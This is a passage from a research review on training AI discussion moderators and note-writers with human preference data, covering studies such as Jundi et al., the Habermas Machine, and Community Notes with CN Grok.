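Since the professionals' replies held their own in direct comparisons, imitating them might seem a good way to improve a model. Jundi and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B, using SFT on 340 professional replies that were not part of the test. Evaluators then compared the fine-tuned model's replies with the original model's. The vote counts here follow from the published percentages:

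| Choice | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.7% | 149 |
| Fine-tuned model | 15.7% | 47 |
| Both good | 24.3% | 73 |
| Both bad | 10.3% | 31 |

This time evaluators clearly preferred the original model, which won 76% of the votes excluding ties. The log-odds in its favour were 1.15, about 24 times as large as in the comparison between professionals and the 70B model. The share of pairs in which both replies were bad also rose from 1% to about 10%, which is less surprising given that both replies came from the smaller model.

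The researchers suggest that 340 examples were too few. The professionals' wording may also have been so unlike what the model would normally write that it learned their brevity but not their judgement about what to ask. The Index SLM developers had a comparable problem with refusals written by people, and solved it by using refusals the model had written. This explanation is a guess, because Jundi and colleagues didn't test replies written by the model.

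Developers usually run SFT on preferred answers before DPO, so one who used these professional replies would begin DPO with a worse moderator. It would be safer to start from the original model, have it write several replies to each comment, and ask evaluators to choose among them. Professionals could help choose or correct the drafts, which would keep the preferred replies closer to the model's own style.

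Better prompts may also be enough for some purposes. When Jundi and colleagues prompted the 70B model to look for problems in a comment before replying, its average score on the Regulation Room comments rose from 0.81 to 0.88. But these scores came from another Llama model, which had already rated replies higher than people did.

### When to step in

Evaluators who compare two replies cannot say that the moderator should have stayed silent. Jundi and colleagues also had Llama reply to 50 comments that the professionals had left alone. People rated these replies 0.79 on average, almost the same as replies to comments that the professionals had responded to. A model trained on such judgements could learn to write pleasant replies to comments that need none.

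*To Facilitate or not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, July 2026) compared when people and models choose to step into a discussion. Ten experts in computational social science, who had practised identifying facilitators' tactics, judged six-comment excerpts from forums, debates and other discussions. Six open models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families judged the same excerpts. The experts flagged malformed excerpts, leaving 721.

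The experts and models rated, from 1 to 5, whether they would encourage something in the discussion, discourage something, or do nothing. Most experts chose to do nothing in most cases. The models chose to intervene much more often, usually to encourage people. In 36 cases (5%), no expert agreed with the majority of the models. In the five most extreme of these, the researchers found people sharing experiences and opinions without quarrelling. The experts saw no need to interrupt, but the models generally chose to encourage the speakers.

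Some of this difference may come from the method. The experts' guidelines included a warning that too many interventions could annoy participants, but the models' prompt did not. The rule for converting ratings into decisions also favoured intervention. A middle rating of 3 for encouragement counted as a decision to intervene, even if the same rater gave doing nothing a 5. This rule applied to people too, but it would inflate the figures more for any rater who often chose the middle of the scale.

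An earlier study, *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos, 2025), supports the finding that the models intervene readily. In it, language models played both the users and the facilitator. The facilitator could stay silent after any comment and was told to act only when necessary, but it stepped in at nearly every opportunity.

But models do not always intervene too often. Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos also had the six models predict where facilitators in recorded discussions had stepped in. OLMo 3 7B identified 99% of these points, but only because it nearly always predicted an intervention. Qwen 2.5 32B identified 11%. A developer would therefore need to test a model with the prompt the platform intends to use.

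The same experiment included ModernBERT, a much smaller classifier trained on facilitators' actual decisions. Its F1 for predicting interventions was 0.478, practically the same as OLMo's 0.476, but OLMo got that score by predicting an intervention nearly every time. For predicting when facilitators stayed silent, ModernBERT's F1 was 0.609 and OLMo's was 0.007. An operator can also adjust ModernBERT's threshold directly. For now, a platform might do better to use a small classifier to determine when to reply and a language model only to write the reply.

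People also disagree about when a moderator should step in. For one excerpt, half of the experts wanted to encourage the participants and half wanted to discourage them, apparently because the two groups were reacting to different comments. Eight of the ten experts gave the same answer every time they saw a repeated excerpt, so their disagreements seem to reflect different standards more than carelessness.

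The choice of evaluators could matter even more for deciding whether to intervene than for wording replies. In *PerspectiveMod*, Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2025) asked five experienced moderators and researchers, and a larger group of crowdworkers, whether each of 225 comments needed moderation. The experts flagged fewer than 30% of the comments, while some crowdworkers flagged up to 90%. Even among the experts, agreement was close to chance (alpha = 0.040). A model trained on the experts' decisions would intervene much less often than one trained on those crowdworkers' decisions.

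A model trained with DPO could learn when to stay silent if evaluators read a thread and chose between a reply and an empty message for some of the preference pairs. A developer could also build such pairs from records of when facilitators spoke or stayed silent, although a facilitator's silence may only mean that they were busy. Either way, evaluators should see what happened next in the discussion when possible, since an unnecessary reply and a well-timed one can have the same words.

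## Systems trained on people's choices between replies

No published study appears to have trained a conversational moderator with DPO on evaluators' choices between replies. Searches of the preprint server arXiv found none as of December 2026. The nearest evidence comes from systems that write answers to hate speech, feedback on coursework, support for people in distress, statements for divided groups, and notes under misleading posts. For some of these systems, nobody chose between replies, and few of the studies compare the trained model with the same model before preference training.

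### Replies to hate speech

Counter-speech answers a hateful post instead of removing it, so it is similar to conversational moderation. Wadhwa, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Northeastern Uni at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, trained Llama 3 to write counter-speech, first with SFT and then with DPO. For the DPO stage, they used the counter-speech already in the dataset as the preferred replies and had GPT-4o write the rejected ones, which supported the hateful post. No person compared two replies, although the researchers describe this stage as alignment with human preferences.

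The dataset has 396 training examples in each of four languages. Wadhwa and colleagues say that they trained only on English, which would give about 400 pairs, but they also put the training set at 1,500 lines, which is close to the total for all four languages. They did not test an untrained Llama, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO. These are the scores from the judge model JudgeLM for the version built on the base model:

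| Language | SFT | SFT and DPO | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 965.5 | 1,191.0 | +41% |
| Italian | 830.0 | 1,004.0 | +27% |
| Basque | 1,107.5 | 1,145.0 | +19% |
| Spanish | 894.5 | 873.0 | +25% |

DPO helped a good deal in English and Italian, a little in Basque and not at all in Spanish. It worsened the validation results of the chat version of Llama 3, so the researchers dropped it there. Replies became longer in every language. Judge models often give longer replies higher scores, but length alone didn't guarantee a better score, since the Spanish replies also got longer without scoring better.

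The pairs also train the model on a very coarse distinction. A reply that endorses hatred is far worse than anything a moderator is likely to write, so learning to reject it does little to help a model choose between two decent replies. The model may just have learned to oppose the post more forcefully. In one example, a post called Jews less than animals. Both SFT models answered that every religion upholds human dignity. The DPO model added a question to the poster that began "Are you saying that you are not aware of it", which Wadhwa and colleagues praise as assertive. They didn't ask any readers whether the question would change a hateful person's mind or start a fight.

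In another, worse example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a post demanded that Britain expel all Muslims, and the background text quoted a Muslim organisation's statement that ISIS terrorists are not true Muslims. The SFT model replied that the violence of a small minority doesn't make all Muslims guilty, while the DPO model replied that most members of ISIS are not Muslims. Wadhwa and colleagues prefer the DPO model's reply because it uses the background text, but that reply turns a religious condemnation into a dubious factual claim that the poster could easily dismiss.

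### Teaching assistants and their drafts

The best evidence from people's choices comes from a university probability course. In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025) collected preferences as part of grading. For each student's answer, a teaching assistant saw two drafts of feedback, one from GPT-4o and one from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and could send either draft, edit one or write something new. After each assignment, the researchers trained the Llama model with DPO on these decisions and used the new version for the next assignment. The system ran in two offerings of the course, one with 330 students and 15 teaching assistants and the other with 289 students and 13 teaching assistants.

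Each round of training used 1,408 pairs on average. When an assistant sent a draft unchanged, it became the preferred answer and the other draft the rejected one. When an assistant edited a draft or wrote new feedback, that text beat both drafts, which made two pairs. This matters because assistants mostly wrote their own:

| Round | Llama model's training | Assistants' own text | Llama draft | GPT-4o draft | Llama's share of accepted drafts |
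|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SFT | 71.2% | 12.5% | 16.3% | 43% |
| 2 | DPO | 49.2% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 58% |
| 3 | DPO | 68.9% | 16.3% | 14.8% | 52% |
| 5 | DPO | 58.7% | 27.5% | 13.8% | 67% |

A formatting bug spoiled the fourth round. Each text the assistants wrote themselves produced two pairs, and their writing was the preferred answer in about 83% of the pairs from the first round and 74% of those from the last. Most of these preferences are therefore evaluators' corrections rather than choices between two drafts.

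Assistants favoured GPT-4o's drafts before DPO and Llama's after it, which suggests that DPO helped. However, the assignments changed each time, and only one assistant graded each problem, so one person's taste could affect the figures. Woodrow and colleagues therefore also ran a blind test, in which ten current and former course staff each judged 60 pairs of drafts on student work that the Llama models hadn't seen. They preferred the DPO model's feedback to GPT-4o's by 56.8% to 40.2%, and found neither acceptable in the remaining 3%. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the DPO model 3.13 for insight, compared with 2.82 for the SFT model and 2.79 for GPT-4o.

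This result shows that a few thousand decisions from ordinary work can be enough to make a small model useful. It is weaker evidence for DPO itself, because the test did not include an untrained Llama or compare the SFT and DPO models directly. The DPO model was also trained on newer feedback that was not used for the SFT model, so more SFT on the assistants' new texts might have achieved most of the gain.

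Woodrow and colleagues had GPT-4o check the feedback against a list of qualities. It found a positive tone in 98.9% of the DPO model's feedback, compared with 93.4% of the teachers'. But it found a suggestion for improvement in only 16.3% of the DPO model's feedback, compared with 22.9% of the GPT-4o drafts and 32.1% of the teachers' feedback. The automatic check may have missed some suggestions, since the staff who preferred the DPO model's feedback mentioned its practical suggestions. If the check is right, the model became more encouraging than the people who trained it and told students less about what to change. This is a concern for anyone who wants to copy the method for moderation, because a moderation model with the same tendency would write pleasant notices that leave users unsure which rule they broke.

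Like these assistants, moderators handle many similar cases under shared standards, write short explanations to people who may not welcome them, and can check a draft before it goes out. A platform could record which drafts its moderators send, edit or replace, and get preference pairs from work they already do. It would have to watch for haste, though, because a busy moderator may send a mediocre draft to save time, and that choice would be recorded as a preference.

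Giving feedback to students also differs from moderation in important ways. Probability problems have right answers, and the model received a sample solution with each one, while hard moderation cases have neither. The system wrote only the feedback and had no influence on the grade, so it never had to justify a decision of its own. Students can't reply in the same thread, and few of them are angry with the person marking their work. Woodrow and colleagues did not measure whether the feedback helped students learn. The equivalent in moderation would be checking what users post after a moderator replies.

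### Votes and ratings in a support forum

Reddit's users already vote on each other's replies, and those votes cost a developer nothing. *LLUMI* (Kim, Ajit and colleagues, 2026) used them to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to draft replies on r/SuicideWatch, a community where people in distress receive support from other members. The paper concerns peer support, not moderation, but its model went through two rounds of DPO with preferences from two groups of people.

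After SFT on 42,503 well-received comments, the first round used 4,390 pairs. Some paired a comment from the top 2% by score with one from the bottom 15% in the same discussion, with a gap of at least 15 points. Others paired one of the two highest-scoring human comments with a reply by the SFT model. In these pairs, the researchers always marked the human comment as preferred, although no voter had compared it with the model's reply.

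Crowdworkers then rated replies for readability, empathy, connection, practical advice and safety. Averaged over the five qualities, the model scored 4.27, GPT-5-nano 4.33 and the original Reddit comments 2.95. For the second round, Kim and colleagues turned these ratings into 675 pairs of replies to the same post, treating the higher-rated reply in each pair as the preferred one.

The two rounds probably taught the model opposite preferences. The first taught it to prefer popular human comments to a model's text. In the second, two of the three possible pairs for each post compared a human comment with a model's reply, and given the averages, the model's reply must usually have won. The community's voters and the crowdworkers may want different things from a reply, and the comments in the survey may also have been less popular than those in the first round. The crowdworkers were strangers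 to the community, and nobody asked the people who had written the posts.

The second round of DPO improved the model's ratings only slightly. Its average rating was about 1.5% below GPT-5-nano's before that round, and the two were within about 1% of each other afterwards. Its replies grew from 239 words to 331, more than twice the length of GPT-5-nano's. Kim and colleagues made their pairs from separate ratings, the method that exaggerated the appeal of generated replies in the study by Jundi and colleagues, so part of what the model learned may have been to write longer replies. The crowdworkers did not rate the untrained Mistral model or the version with SFT alone, so the study can't show how much either round of DPO contributed.

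### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine mediates for groups that disagree about politics. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained it on participants' ratings and rankings, using a reward model instead of DPO.

Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts group statements, for instance 32, meant to express what the members have in common. A second model, the personalised reward model, uses each member's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each draft, which means 160 predictions for five people and 32 drafts. The system converts the predictions into a ranking for each person and runs a simulated election. The members see the winning statements, criticise the one they rank highest, and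 receive revised versions.

Suppose that the system has only three drafts. Draft A leans towards one side, B leans towards the other, and C is a compromise. The reward model predicts these rankings:

| Predicted ranking | Number of people |
|---|---|
| A, then C, then B | 2 |
| B, then C, then A | 2 |
| C, then A, then B | 1 |

C would come last if only first choices counted, but three of the five people prefer C to A, and three prefer C to B. The Schulze method, one of the voting rules suited to this job, picks the draft that beats every other head-to-head, if there is one, and otherwise compares chains of wins. Under this rule, two nearly identical versions of A would not split A's support.

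A DPO model trained on the same rankings would learn an average preference and apply it to every group. The Habermas Machine keeps each person's predicted preferences separate until the election, so its answer depends on who is in the discussion. This avoids part of the problem with pooling conflicting preferences. A developer can also change the voting rule without retraining either model, for example to give a dissatisfied minority more weight.

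To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and picked one person in each to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group liked best, but they were not professionals. The other group members saw one statement from the person and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words compared with 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

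The training data came from 2,110 people, and there is some evidence that it mattered. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed more to people's endorsement than any other part of the system. The reward model, built on Chinchilla, an old and fairly small language model, also did better than a much larger model that had only a prompt, which Tessler and colleagues identify as Gemini 1.5 Pro. Although Gemini 1.5 Pro is itself out of date, this comparison is the clearest sign in any of these projects that people's preferences can teach a model something that a stronger model without that training lacks. However, it concerns the model that chooses between drafts, not the one that writes them, which learned through SFT on highly rated statements.

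Besides asking whether people liked the statements, the researchers measured whether opinions within each group converged. The gap between the shares of each group that agreed and disagreed with a position widened by about eight percentage points after mediation. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. There was no such change when people only read and rated each other's opinions. Opinions also converged in the rounds where the human mediator beat the machine, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

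Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, based on a numerical comparison of the texts. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. But opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) includes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas never treated agreement as the goal of discussion.

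In moderation, if one user has called another an idiot, a statement that both endorse might not mention that the insult broke a rule. The experiments avoided such cases, since the researchers removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments and group members never addressed each other directly. The system also needs a written opinion from everyone, which a moderator on a busy forum would rarely have. It would suit a long dispute between a few regular users better than a single rude comment from a stranger.

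### Ratings from people who usually disagree

Community Notes does something similar for a whole platform. On X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at the centre of the system, which predicts each rating:

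rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous a particular rater is. The term f_u · f_n measures how well the rater's viewpoint fits the note's. The last term, i_n, is the note's own helpfulness after accounting for these factors, and it determines whether X shows the note.

In a simplified example without μ and i_u, left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. A partisan note gets 1.0 from everyone on the left and 0 from everyone on the right. The formula fits these ratings with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of −0.5 for the note. A broader note averages 0.7 on both sides, so its helpfulness is 0.7. If 80% of the raters lean left, the partisan note has the higher average rating, at 0.8, but the broader note still ranks higher on helpfulness.

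DPO, which doesn't correct for the mix of raters, would favour the partisan note, because the 80% on the left would choose it.

Li and colleagues proposed using these ratings to train models that write notes. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, a reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft. The system would calculate a helpfulness score from those predictions, and reinforcement learning would train the note-writing model to raise that score. They report no training results, and they warn that a model could learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, or settle on a bland style that offends nobody. A developer could use the same score to build DPO pairs by preferring the more broadly helpful of two notes on a post, but none of these papers reports trying this.

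#### What a writer can do without training on ratings

An AI note writer trained on ratings would have to beat a strong baseline. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a three-month test of an AI writer on X. The writer searched the web and X, drafted notes from prompts and filtered out weak ones, without any training on the ratings. Li and Bakker compared its 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

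The AI's notes reached helpful status 13% of the time, compared with 18% for the human ones. But X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI's notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. Li and Bakker also compared individual ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI's notes scored about 0.10 higher than the human ones among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. If training on ratings from both sides works as Li and colleagues hope, it would help most with right-leaning raters.

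#### CN Grok

X has since trained such a writer, called CN Grok. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* as a version of the company's Grok model with extra training on Community Notes data, including what people had previously found helpful. They don't say whether that training used DPO, reinforcement learning or another method, or how many ratings it involved.

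CN Grok is part of a larger system, the Community Writer. In June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all notes proposed on X and 52% of those that reached helpful status, though its notes received only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. Of the ratings on its notes, 29% went to notes that reached helpful status, compared with 17% for notes by X's top human writers.

None of this shows that training on ratings made CN Grok a better writer. The Community Writer also uses the ordinary Grok 4.20 with a detailed prompt. One model picks out posts that are likely to earn a helpful note. Each writer produces up to three drafts, another model selects the best, and several filters then reject weak ones. A further model deletes notes whose early ratings look poor. Volunteers' ratings shaped several of these parts too, so the community's preferences clearly affect the system, but much of that effect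 may come from choosing and discarding notes, as in the Habermas Machine.

X has the data for a better test. When both CN Grok and Grok 4.20 produced a note that passed the filters, the system submitted CN Grok's, and on a random 10% of posts it was also allowed to submit Grok 4.20's. Comparing the two sets of notes would come close to measuring what the extra training added, at least for drafts good enough to pass. Miller and colleagues do not report that comparison. Other researchers may struggle to repeat the training because X forbids using its content to train foundation or frontier models.

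#### Feedback in words

People can also improve a note without training any model. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note, volunteers rate it and write suggestions, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions written by early May, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Notes generally became more helpful as Grok revised them, though not with every revision. The largest improvements came from suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim. Grok often adopted factual corrections and added context, but rarely accepted subjective views about policy.

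A written suggestion can show exactly which sentence in a draft is wrong, unlike a choice between two drafts. A colleague could similarly help a moderator improve a draft to an angry user by explaining what to change. But the suggestion helps only with that draft unless the developer also keeps it for training.

Despite these improvements, collaborative notes reached helpful status less often than notes by people or AI alone. This may be partly because the collaborative notes mostly covered posts that had attracted no other notes. De and colleagues also point to a shortage of raters. Each version received about 11 ratings or suggestions on average, and Miller and colleagues found that a note generally needs at least 10 ratings to reach helpful status. Every revision counts as a new note, so it has to collect ratings again. A moderator's reply in an ordinary thread would attract far fewer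 raters than a note on a widely read post, so most platforms could not collect enough ratings from opposing groups on each reply. They would have to pay evaluators with different views to judge a sample of replies.
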